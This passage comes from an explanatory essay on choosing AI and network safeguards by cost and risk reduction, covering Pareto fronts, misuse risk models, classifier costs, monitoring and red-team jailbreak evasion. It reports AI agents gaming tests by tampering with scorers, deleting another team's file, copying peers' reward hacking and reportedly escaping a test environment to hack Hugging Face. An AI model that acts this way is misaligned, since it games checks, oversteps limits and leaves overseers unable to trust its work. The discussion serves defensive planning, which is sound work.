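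Dependencies of 0.256 and 0.3 are very hard to tell apart. With both network safeguards, the connection would go down 4.31 times in ten years at the lower value and 4.59 times at the higher one, a difference of about one failure every 36 years. No trial that an eHealth provider could afford would detect this difference. A 6% discount on service quality would also be enough to reverse the recommendation.

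However, a wrong choice this close to the break-even point costs little. If the dependency is 0.3 and the service buys the service-quality safeguard anyway, it loses less than $1,000 over ten years. If the dependency is zero and the service doesn't buy it, it misses out on $5,160, about 5% of the overall cost. The decision about biometric authentication is much more robust, since that safeguard removes at least $81,360 of risk for $10,000 whatever else the service buys. An analyst could usefully report which safeguards belong in the set under any plausible numbers and which depend on a guess.

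### A shortcut that discards the best set

Tran and colleagues suggest that if a set of safeguards already makes every risk acceptable, the analyst can often save work in the third step by not considering larger sets that contain it.

This shortcut discards the best set in their own example. All eight sets in their list contain biometric authentication, the second handheld and the redundant connection, and these three are enough to make every risk acceptable. The analyst would therefore keep only the set made up of those three, at $111,500. (Adding the four missing sets to the list would leave one more candidate, at $121,500.) The best set also includes the software update, which saves $8,000 for $1,000, and the contract, which saves $5,760 for $3,000, so it costs $9,760 less than the three safeguards alone.

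The shortcut would be valid if the service wanted to spend as little as possible on safeguards while meeting its acceptance criteria, since adding a safeguard to an acceptable set only increases spending. It doesn't work for minimizing overall cost, because an extra safeguard can save more than it costs by further reducing a risk that was already acceptable.

A method called branch and bound discards sets without this danger. The analyst works out the lowest overall cost that any set in a group could have, and drops the whole group if that is higher than the cost of a set already found. In the eHealth case, 32 of the 64 sets leave out biometric authentication. Even with the other five safeguards in place, the residual risk would be $147,200 before counting what they cost. This is more than $101,740, so one calculation rules out all 32 sets. The same reasoning rules out every set without the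 second handheld, which leaves 16. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), researchers have used branch and bound to choose safeguards on a type of attack tree that includes countermeasures.

### When a ranked list is good enough

Health economists call a list of interventions ordered by cost-effectiveness a league table. The buyer starts at the top and works down until the money runs out. This gives the best result for the budget under three conditions:

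- The benefits add up, so each safeguard removes the same amount of risk whatever else is in place.
- No safeguard requires or excludes another.
- The buyer can purchase any fraction of a safeguard for the same fraction of its cost and benefit, or each safeguard is small compared with the budget.

*S4HARA*, a planning system for HIV budgets, relies on these conditions. It treats the amount spent on each programme as adjustable and funds programmes in order of cost-effectiveness until the budget is spent.

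The invented AI company from the introduction fails the third condition. Suppose it has $200,000 a year to spend. Access controls are at the top of its list, at $0.20 per dollar of risk removed, so it buys them for $60,000. The remaining $140,000 won't cover the output classifier ($150,000) or monitoring ($200,000), so the company leaves it unspent and removes $300,000 of risk. Buying the classifier instead of access controls would have removed $600,000.

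Choosing a set of safeguards within a budget is a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable combination of items without exceeding a weight limit. Dakin and Tsiachristas (2024) explain in *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* that reading down a league table is the "greedy" method for this problem. If the benefits add up, the greedy method falls short of the best result by at most the benefit of the first item that doesn't fit. This shortfall is tiny when there are a hundred small safeguards to choose from, but it can be large when there are only three large ones.

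Buying fractions of safeguards doesn't fully solve the invented company's problem, because its safeguards overlap. Suppose it could apply each safeguard to part of its traffic at a proportional cost. If it followed the list, it would buy all of the access controls and 14/15 of the classifier, and remove $692,000 of risk. Buying the whole classifier and 5/6 of the access controls also costs $200,000, but removes $700,000. The loss from following the list is now only about 1%.

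A ranked list can also be unreliable when there is a second limit besides the budget. Dakin and Tsiachristas constructed an example with 23 health interventions, a budget of £1.4 billion and 128,000 hours in operating theatres. The best combination produced 739,332 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health), compared with 732,243 from a league table modified to respect both limits. The difference is only 1% of the total because two large programmes that both methods chose account for almost all of the benefit. Among the remaining interventions, the best combination produced about 66% more. An AI company with a fixed budget and a fixed number of reviewers has the same kind of problem, because a safeguard that costs little may use up the reviewers' time.

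All this assumes that the analyst knows the effects. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox has shown that ranking can also fail when the effects are uncertain and correlated.

### Searching when there are too many sets

An analyst could check all 64 sets in the eHealth case in a spreadsheet. With more safeguards, it soon becomes hard to check every set, especially if each one requires an experiment instead of a short calculation.

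Luo and Han (2026) faced this difficulty in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, where they tested 15 defences against 19 attacks on language models. The defences could form 32,768 sets, even ignoring the order in which they are applied, so the researchers worked in stages. They grouped the defences by where they act, such as on the user's request or on the finished answer, and dropped those that made the model's ordinary answers much worse. They then tested the rest against a few representative attacks and combined only the best from each group. No single defence was best against every attack, but some combinations gave substantial protection with little loss of quality. This method is practical, but it could drop a defence that works well only in combination.

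When analysts already have numerical estimates of the effects, they can use integer programming. They give each safeguard a variable that is 1 if they buy it and 0 if they don't, and a solver finds the values that maximise the total benefit within the budget. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out such a program for choosing the components of an AI agent. If two components can't work together, their variables may add up to at most 1. If one component requires another, its variable can't exceed the other's. However, the program still calculates the total benefit by adding up the separate benefits, so it can't represent two safeguards that partly overlap.

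Overlap is easy to include in the program when all the safeguards act on one event, because their combined effect is a product and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. For the two network safeguards, the fraction of failures that remains is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 without the dependency and 0.153 with it. The dependency multiplies the remainder by 1.7, so the program can include ln 1.7 as a penalty that applies only if the service buys both. This doesn't work when several branches of the diagram feed into the same harm, because their contributions are added and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms.

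*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) studies a closely related problem: how much damage an attacker can do with a given budget. It proves that even the simplest version is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case.

In their example of a factory, a cyberattack costs the attacker 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Destroying the production robot takes two steps that together cost 5 units and do $310,000 of damage. Alone, one step does $10,000 of damage and the other does none. An attacker with 5 units who ranked the steps by damage per unit of cost would start with the cyberattack, have too little left to destroy the robot, and do $210,000 of damage instead of $310,000. Defenders make the same mistake if they individually rank safeguards that are only useful together.

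Large attack trees can still be manageable if no event feeds into more than one other event. An algorithm can then start at the outermost branches, find the best options for each, and discard the inferior ones before moving inwards. In the experiments of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, this reduced the computing time from several hours to less than 0.1 seconds. They used integer programming for attack trees with shared events, but left open the case where events are shared and the attacker's steps can also fail.

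### Pareto fronts

A buyer who hasn't fixed a budget may want to see what each budget would achieve. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the eHealth case, 19 of the 64 sets are on the front for money spent and residual risk. The table shows five of them.

| Cost over ten years | Best set for that money | Residual risk |
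|---|---|---|
| $5,500 | Contract, second handheld | $236,800 |
| $11,500 | Contract, second handheld, software update, redundant connection | $161,600 |
| $18,500 | Biometric authentication, second handheld, software update, redundant connection | $86,000 |
| $21,500 | The same four and the contract | $80,240 |
| $36,500 | All six | $65,840 |

The best set includes the contract at a budget of $11,500, excludes it at $18,500, and includes it again at $21,500. No ranked list could reproduce this, because a list only adds safeguards as the budget grows.

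Attackers also differ from network failures because they choose where to strike. *Structured but Fragile* therefore measures risk by the attacker's chance of success on the most promising path, instead of adding up all the paths. By this measure, blocking one path may not reduce risk until the defender blocks an easier one.

*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) computes Pareto fronts for such attackers. It adds defences to attack trees, and the front shows how much the attacker must spend for each amount the defender spends. In a small example, the attacker can choose between an attack that costs 5 and one that costs 10. Blocking the first costs the defender 4, and blocking the second costs 8.

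| Defences | Defender's cost | Attacker's lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| First only | 4 | 10 |
| Second only | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 12 | No attack possible |

The algorithm discards the option of using only the second defence, because it costs 8 and the attacker uses the cheaper attack instead. On its own, the second defence would have an infinite cost per unit of risk reduction, but it stops the attacker completely once the first defence is in place. In a larger tree, the algorithm repeats this step at every junction and passes only the remaining options to the next one.

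For trees with 300 to 325 events, the algorithm took about a thousandth of a second. If an event feeds into several others, the algorithm counts it more than once and can give a wrong answer, so Copae and colleagues developed a second method based on binary decision diagrams, a compact way of storing yes-or-no functions. This method took about 1,000 seconds at the same size. Checking every combination took nearly 10,000 seconds for some diagrams with fewer than 50 events. In the worst case, every set of defences lies on the front, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in running time.

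They also analysed a published example about stealing money through a cash machine or online banking. The defender's first worthwhile purchase cost 30 when they counted a shared phishing step twice, but when they correctly counted it once, spending 20 already raised the attacker's cost from 80 to 90. These costs have no units. To convert them into residual risk, an analyst would need to know how many attackers are willing to spend 80 but not 90.

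For AI safeguards, a Pareto front can show how many more harmless requests a model refuses as protection increases. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) compared 18 safeguard configurations on Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, and found that only four were on the front.

| Configuration on the front | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic-Smooth | 81% | 24% |
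| LlamaGuard-3 alone | 66% | 28% |
| LlamaGuard-3 with a second check | 49% | 33% |
| WildGuard with a second check | 43% | 84% |

Each of the other fourteen, including the model without any safeguards, was worse than one of these four on at least one measure and no better on the other. Moving from the third configuration to the fourth reduces successful attacks by 6 percentage points but increases refusals of harmless requests by 51 points. A company could still prefer the fourth if a successful attack would be catastrophic. To compute an overall cost, it would have to put a price on both kinds of error. On a second model, InternVL3, six of the 18 configurations were on the Pareto front. That model already refused 53% of harmless requests without any safeguards, so a company that could tolerate at most 50% would have to choose a different model.

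## Building the model for a deployed AI system

AI companies have no data comparable to the eHealth provider's network logs for most of their risks, because much misuse goes unnoticed and the worst outcomes may never have happened. To use the same procedure, an analyst must first draw the path from misuse to harm and estimate how often people follow it. The analyst also needs the costs of the safeguards, including losses to honest users whose requests the system wrongly refuses.

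### A risk graph for misuse

SaferAI, the research organisation that scored companies' safety frameworks, published a method for the first part of this job in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the risk of each misuse scenario from four factors:

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker a year × probability of success × harm per success

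The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. In cybersecurity this gives 560 combinations, so the analyst keeps only a plausible and representative few.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and the attack itself into stages.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who use little or no AI, mostly from past incidents.
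4. Pick indicators of what an AI model can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Estimate how the factors change as the scores rise, using a panel of experts.
6. Draw random values from the range for each factor many times over, which gives a range of possible losses.

If an attacker has to complete several stages, the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the earlier stages succeeded. If two independent routes lead to the same goal, the attacker fails only when both fail. For example, routes with success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give a combined success probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58.

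The method is designed to estimate how much AI adds to a risk that already exists. An invented fraud scenario shows the calculation.

| Factor (all figures invented) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 200 | 250 |
| Attempts per group a year | 10 | 12 |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Risk a year | $10 million | $22.5 million |

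AI adds $12.5 million a year to the risk, and safeguards on the AI system can't remove more than that. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of the attackers' use of the system, and the blocked attackers go back to working by hand. The classifier then removes 0.9 × $12.5 million = $11.25 million. An analyst who applied the 0.9 to the whole $22.5 million risk would get $20.25 million, almost twice as much. The reduction is less than $11.25 million if some blocked attackers switch to another company's model.

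Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained the increase across the nine models. AI helped attackers most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage, although this varied widely between cases. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

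A finished model built with SaferAI's method can show at which stage a defence would help most, or how much mitigation a developer needs to stay below a risk threshold. To work out how much its mitigations reduce risk, the developer also has to find out how well each safeguard works, because none of the method's four factors is the effect of a safeguard.

### Where the safeguards attach

As in the eHealth case, an analyst can add the missing effects by drawing an arrow from each safeguard to the factor it reduces.

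| Safeguard | Factor it reduces |
|---|---|
| Access controls | Number of attackers who can use the system |
| Usage limits | Attempts per attacker |
| Output classifier | Probability of success at the stages where AI helps |
| Monitoring with bans | Attempts per attacker, and sometimes the harm, if the company can warn victims in time |

An analyst can easily count a safeguard twice here. If the experts who estimated the probability of success were imagining the product as sold, with its classifier running, their estimate already reflects the classifier's effect, and multiplying by (1 − effect) would apply it again. The analyst therefore has to tell the experts exactly which version of the system to imagine.

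The factors can also influence each other. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attempt an attack when it is more likely to succeed, although their models leave this out. A safeguard that makes misuse harder may therefore also discourage attempts. If a classifier halves the probability of success and attempts fall by 20% as a result, successful attacks fall by 60% (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6), but a laboratory test would measure only the 50% reduction in the probability of success.

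### Exposure under different release conditions

The number of attackers who can use a model depends heavily on how the developer releases it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an exposure multiplier, which is the harm that AI adds under one release condition divided by the harm it would add through a public API (an interface that lets anyone send requests to the model). The paper estimates the multipliers for cyberattacks involving a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

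| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Harm added by AI a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2.00 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1.00 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The ranges reflect different types of attacker. A multiplier below 1 equals one minus an effect, so the analyst can convert the table into effects for an annotated risk model. Across all attackers, safety filters have an effect of 1 − 39.3 ÷ 67.9 = 0.42 and restricting access to vetted users has an effect of more than 0.99, both relative to a public API. Compared with open weights, an API with safety filters has an effect of 0.71, so an effect means little unless the analyst states the baseline.

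Anterola and colleagues break the multiplier down further:

Exposure = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who get access, C is how much of the model's capability they can use, T is how much they can do in a given time, and D is the share of misuse that goes undetected. Access controls reduce A, classifiers reduce C, usage limits reduce T, and monitoring reduces D. L is leakage, which would include attackers using a stolen copy of the model. L is added at the end, so the harm from leakage would remain even with perfect filters and monitoring.

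For vetted access, A ranges from 0.01 for low-skilled attackers, who rarely pass an identity check, to nearly 1 for governments, which can pose as legitimate customers. A single effect for identity checks is therefore an average over different attackers. If the checks keep out 99% of amateurs but only 1% of professionals, and each group would cause half of the harm, the effect is 0.5. If professionals later account for 90% of the harm, the effect falls to about 0.11, even though the checks work as well as before against each group.

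Anterola and colleagues call these multipliers uncited priors, meaning their own starting guesses, and say that real values would require audits of, for example, how often a false identity gets through. The dollar figures also depend on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An error in a multiplier could change the order of the table's rows, while an error in the cybercrime estimate would only scale every row equally.

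The probability of success is also uncertain. For skilled criminals attacking large companies, Anterola and colleagues use 0.60, because Mythos Preview took over a simulated corporate network in 6 out of 10 test runs. They get 0.084 when they multiply separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, and they don't resolve the difference. Using the lower number would reduce the public API figure from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to produce a figure.

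A model like this can still give a developer a target. Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion a year, taken from a California law that defines catastrophic risk, although the law's figure applies to a single incident rather than an annual total. Bringing $67.9 billion below this benchmark would require reducing exposure to about 1.5% of its level with a public API. The safeguards would need a combined effect of more than 0.98, and the developer could test whether they achieve it.

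### How much the baseline varies between models

How much risk a safeguard removes also depends on how often the model misbehaves without it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. For each of 20 models, the test averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The averages ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

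Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks a year and can spend $50,000 on a monitor that prevents half of all cheating. If agents cheated on these tasks as often as they did in the test, the cost per prevented case of cheating would depend almost entirely on which agent the company used.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheats in 10,000 tasks | Cheats prevented | Cost per cheat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
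| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 | 40 | $1,250 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 | 400 | $125 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1,860 | 930 | $54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 | 3,140 | $16 |

The monitor has the same price and effect in every row, but its cost per cheat prevented varies by a factor of almost 80. Gray Swan's reports on the two Gemini 4 models are dated six days apart, and one model cheated less than half as often as the other. A company that switches models should therefore recalculate its ranking, even if it keeps the same supplier.

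These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote to study cheating, so they probably overstate how often agents cheat on everyday work. They also don't measure how much harm each incident does. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. One incident like this could do more harm than thousands of deleted files, so the analyst needs a separate event in the graph for each kind of cheating, with its own consequence.

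A company can overestimate a safeguard's effect if it uses the same monitor to measure the baseline. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts how often models cheat in its evaluations with an automated monitor, and describes the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Suppose a company measures its baseline with a monitor that catches 80 out of 100 cheats, then installs that monitor as a safeguard. It would record a baseline of 80, see the monitor catch all 80, and estimate the effect as 1 instead of 0.8, which would lead it to believe that no risk remained.

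### Safeguards that need each other

A monitor that only writes to a log doesn't stop anything. Its effect is a product:

Effect = share of misuse detected × share of detected misuse that the company stops

If a hypothetical company detects 80% of misuse and stops 75% of what it detects, it stops 60% of all misuse, an effect of 0.6. The effect is zero if nobody responds to alerts, or if staff are ready to ban accounts but get no alerts.

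Bans, in turn, depend on identity checks. If anyone can open a new account with a new email address, a banned fraudster can be back within minutes. Suppose monitoring with bans has an effect of 0.2 when accounts are anonymous, but 0.6 when each account belongs to a verified person. The formula from the eHealth case gives this dependency:

d = 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = −2

Tran and colleagues' rules don't allow a negative dependency. An analyst who entered zero instead would calculate a combined effect of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for identity checks and monitoring. The true value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the remaining risk is 0.2, half the 0.4 the analyst would calculate.

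The analyst can avoid this problem by treating a combination of safeguards as a separate item with its own cost and effect.

| Option (all figures invented) | Cost a year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $400,000 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring with bans | $500,000 | 0.2 |
| Identity checks and monitoring with bans | $900,000 | 0.8 |

The company may choose at most one of these rows. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and the bundle can still have ordinary dependencies with other safeguards, such as a classifier. Bundling makes sense only where the analyst can give a reason why one safeguard needs another, because bundling every possible combination would require the exponential number of estimates that the pairwise annotation was meant to avoid. Parts that can work alone, such as identity checks, should also stay on the list, or the company might pay for a whole bundle when one part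 would have been enough.

It may not be obvious what the bundle has to include for groups of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had caught and rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others.

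A monitor that rejects bad work but leaves it where other agents can read it may therefore stop one incident and contribute to several more. Hiding rejected work from other agents would be a sensible addition to the bundle, but it might not be enough, since agents also cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the shared record was still empty.

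### What the safeguards cost

In the eHealth case, a safeguard's cost was its price plus some maintenance. For an AI system, much of the cost depends on traffic, because the company pays for computing each time a safeguard checks something and loses a little goodwill each time a safeguard wrongly refuses a request.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on computing, handles 10 million requests, and loses $3 of business for each request it wrongly refuses.

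Computing = $2,000,000 × 0.237 = $474,000

Refusals = 10,000,000 × 0.0038 × $3 = $114,000

Total = $588,000 a year

These costs can change quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system in which a check that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system used a fortieth of the computing of a single full classifier that the researchers had built for comparison, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, the invented company would lose at most $15,000 a year to wrong refusals instead of $114,000. A ranking made in 2026 with 2025 costs could therefore be badly wrong about classifiers.

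The $3 is the weakest number in this calculation. Refusing to write a joke costs the company almost nothing, but a hospital that can't get an answer about drug doses may cancel its contract. The company could estimate the cost of a refusal by comparing how many customers leave after one with how many leave otherwise.

#### Reviewers and false alarms

The cost of monitoring is mostly people's time, and false alarms use up most of that time. Suppose 1,000 of the invented company's 10 million requests are attempts at misuse. Its monitor flags 80% of these and only 0.1% of harmless requests.

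Correct alarms = 1,000 × 0.8 = 800

False alarms = 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about 7% of the alarms are correct, even though the monitor wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless requests. Harmless requests are so common that these false alarms far outnumber all the cases of real misuse. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 10,800 alarms takes 1,800 hours, about a year's work for one reviewer.

If the monitor flags 1% of harmless requests instead, there are about 100,800 alarms and the company needs more than nine reviewers. If it has only three, they can check about a third of the alarms. The share of misuse that the company stops then falls from 60% to about 19%, assuming the reviewers can't tell in advance which alarms are serious. False alarms therefore make monitoring both more expensive and less effective. An analyst who relies on a test with unlimited reviewers will overestimate how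 much misuse the company stops.

#### Using an expensive check sparingly

A company can often save most of the cost of a check by using it only where a mistake would do serious damage. Suppose an AI agent takes 1 million actions a year, with a total expected loss of $1 million. Only 20,000 of those actions, such as deleting data or sending money, are hard to undo, but they account for 95% of the expected loss. A powerful model can check any action for $0.50 and prevents 80% of the harm from the actions it checks.

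| Actions checked (all figures invented) | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per dollar of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 that are hard to undo | $10,000 | $760,000 | $0.01 |
| The other 980,000 | $490,000 | $40,000 | $12.25 |
| All of them | $500,000 | $800,000 | $0.63 |

The check costs an average of $0.63 per dollar saved across all actions, but nearly all of the money is spent on actions where it costs twelve times what it saves. An analyst should therefore list its use on those actions and its use on the rest as separate safeguards. The saving from checking only dangerous actions depends on knowing which ones are dangerous, and a harmful action that looks routine would go unchecked.

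#### Delay, shared systems and the cost of the analysis

If a classifier that approves answers before users see them adds half a second to each of 10 million replies a year, users wait almost 1,400 hours longer. If users' time is worth $20 an hour, that delay costs about $28,000 a year. The delay is more noticeable with an agent that calls the model 50 times for one task, because it adds 25 seconds. Reviewing conversations afterwards avoids the delay but can't prevent the first harmful answer.

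Some safeguards share equipment. For example, a classifier and a monitoring team might both need a system for storing conversations. If this system costs $100,000 and the analyst includes it in the cost of each safeguard, the total for the pair will be $100,000 too high. The analyst should list shared equipment separately and count its cost once in any set of safeguards that needs it.

The analysis itself also takes time and money. A single risk model built with SaferAI's method can take experts up to a month of part-time work, according to Murray and colleagues, who also experimented with using language models in place of experts. Testing safeguards costs money too. Gray Swan, for example, has paid more than $1 million in prizes to people who try to break AI models in its public competitions. A small company could easily spend more on choosing between two safeguards than it would lose by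 picking the wrong one.

### An invented deployment with three safeguards

The rest of the calculation uses a hypothetical AI service, larger than the chat assistant from the introduction. People try to misuse it 1,000 times a year. If nothing blocks these attempts, 10% of them cause harm, and each harmful attempt costs $50,000.

Risk without safeguards = 1,000 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000,000 a year

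The $50,000 includes only harm that wouldn't have happened without the service. The company can choose from three safeguards.

| Safeguard (all figures invented) | Cost a year | Effect | Stand-alone ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | $400,000 | 0.5 | $0.16 |
| Output classifier | $600,000 | 0.9 | $0.13 |
| Monitoring with bans | $500,000 | 0.6 | $0.17 |

Monitoring already includes the staff who respond to alarms, so it is a bundle. For now, we assume that the three safeguards are independent, so their dependencies are zero. With identity checks and the classifier, for example, the residual risk is $5,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = $250,000.

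| Safeguards in place | Residual risk | Cost of safeguards | Overall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000,000 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
| Identity checks | $2,500,000 | $400,000 | $2,900,000 |
| Monitoring | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Classifier | $500,000 | $600,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Identity checks, monitoring | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $1,900,000 |
| Identity checks, classifier | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
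| Classifier, monitoring | $200,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,300,000 |
| All three | $100,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,600,000 |

The classifier alone has the lowest overall cost, at $1.1 million a year. Once it is in place, only $500,000 of risk remains. Identity checks would remove half of that for $400,000, or $1.60 per dollar of risk removed. Monitoring would cost $1.67 per dollar of risk removed.

This result doesn't depend on whether bans work without identity checks. If monitoring has an effect of only 0.2 with anonymous accounts, the overall cost of the classifier and monitoring together rises from $1.3 million to $1.5 million, and the classifier alone is still the best option. Sharing $100,000 of equipment between the two would reduce their overall cost from $1.3 million to $1.2 million, which wouldn't change the recommendation either.

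The baseline matters more. If the risk without safeguards were below about $670,000 a year, none of the three would be worth its price. Between $670,000 and $8 million, the classifier alone is best. Above $8 million, the company should add identity checks, because halving the risk that the classifier leaves is then worth more than the $400,000 they cost. The classifier alone is therefore best over a 12-fold range of baselines, but in Gray Swan's test, the cheating rates of the best and worst models differed by a factor of 78.

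## Effects measured by testing safeguards

In the invented deployment, the company should buy the classifier alone because its effect is 0.9. A real company would try to get this number from a test. It could run a few hundred prepared attacks against the classifier and count how many it blocks, or pay a red team to look for a way past it. Neither test measures the effect used in the risk model.

### Blocked attacks, hours of effort and prevented harm

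Tests and risk models involve three different quantities.

| Quantity | Unit | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed test set that the safeguard blocks | Percentage | The classifier blocks 95 of 100 prepared attacks |
| Effort a determined red team needs to get past it | Hours or dollars | An expert finds a way past after 27 hours |
| Harm prevented in the world | Fraction from 0 to 1 | Successful frauds fall from 100 a year to 40, an effect of 0.6 |

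Only the prevented harm belongs in the risk model. The other two are evidence about it, but converting them into an estimate of prevented harm requires knowing how many attackers there are, how long they keep trying, and what they could have done without the AI system.

An analyst using the share of attacks blocked needs to account for those the model would refuse without the safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers against attacks held back from training. The model refused 14% of these attacks on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers therefore cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to at most 5%.

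Effect on this test set = 1 − 5 ÷ 86 ≈ 0.94

The correction is small because the model refused so little on its own. If it had refused 80% of attempts, the classifiers would have cut successes from 20% to 5%, an effect of only 0.75.

A test can also make a safeguard look worse than it is, because attackers who get past a classifier often receive poorer answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with two attacks on Claude Opus 4. The model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

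### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, give the fullest published method for getting from red-team hours to harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Theirs is about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The method has eight steps:

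1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that covers one path to harm.
2. Red teamers try to get the protected system to answer these requests. For each person, the developer plots the hours spent against the requests fulfilled, which gives an evasion-cost curve.
3. A second team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. The main red team keeps its accounts, because constant bans would leave it little time to look for weaknesses, but the developer adds this delay each time it would have lost one.
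4. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond what the red teamers had time to try.
5. Experts estimate time-cost curves, which give a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work. One curve describes a world without the AI system, and another describes the system without safeguards.
6. The developer adds the evasion time to the second curve. If a novice would reach a certain chance of success after 200 hours with the unprotected system, and evasion takes 100 hours, the same chance now takes 300 hours.
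7. Experts estimate the willingness-to-pay distribution, which describes how much time different novices will spend on an attempt.
8. The developer calculates the annual harm with the protected system and subtracts the annual harm without any deployment.

Annual harm = attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success

Uplift = annual harm with the protected system − annual harm without the system

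The uplift is the risk that the AI system adds despite its safeguards. An annotated risk model needs the fraction of added risk that the safeguards remove, which an analyst can calculate from the same curves.

Effect = (harm unprotected − harm protected) ÷ (harm unprotected − harm without the system)

Suppose 100 novices a year attempt a serious crime. Each hour of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without AI, and 0.05 points with an unprotected AI system. A red teamer needs 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a field. In that time, the red teamer would have lost 12 accounts, which take 5 hours each to replace. Evasion therefore takes 100 hours, after which the novice can work as if the system were unprotected.

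| Hours a novice will spend (all figures invented) | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| 400 | 30 | 4% | 20% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| Successes a year | | 3.4 | 17 | 12 |

Effect = (17 − 12) ÷ (17 − 3.4) ≈ 0.37

The safeguards take up 100 hours of every novice's time. This removes five-eighths of the added risk from novices who will spend 200 hours, but only one-eighth from those who will spend 1,000. A red team can measure the 100 hours, but the effect depends just as much on the first column of the table, which comes from expert judgement.

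The effect would also fall if somebody published the jailbreak, because later offenders could skip most of the search. When Clymer and colleagues simulated this case with example figures, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, since novices still needed time to use the system's help. A developer that fixed the problem or restricted access within a month would therefore have acted in time. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and leave open how to handle harms that take only a few days to carry out.

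### Which assumptions a developer can check

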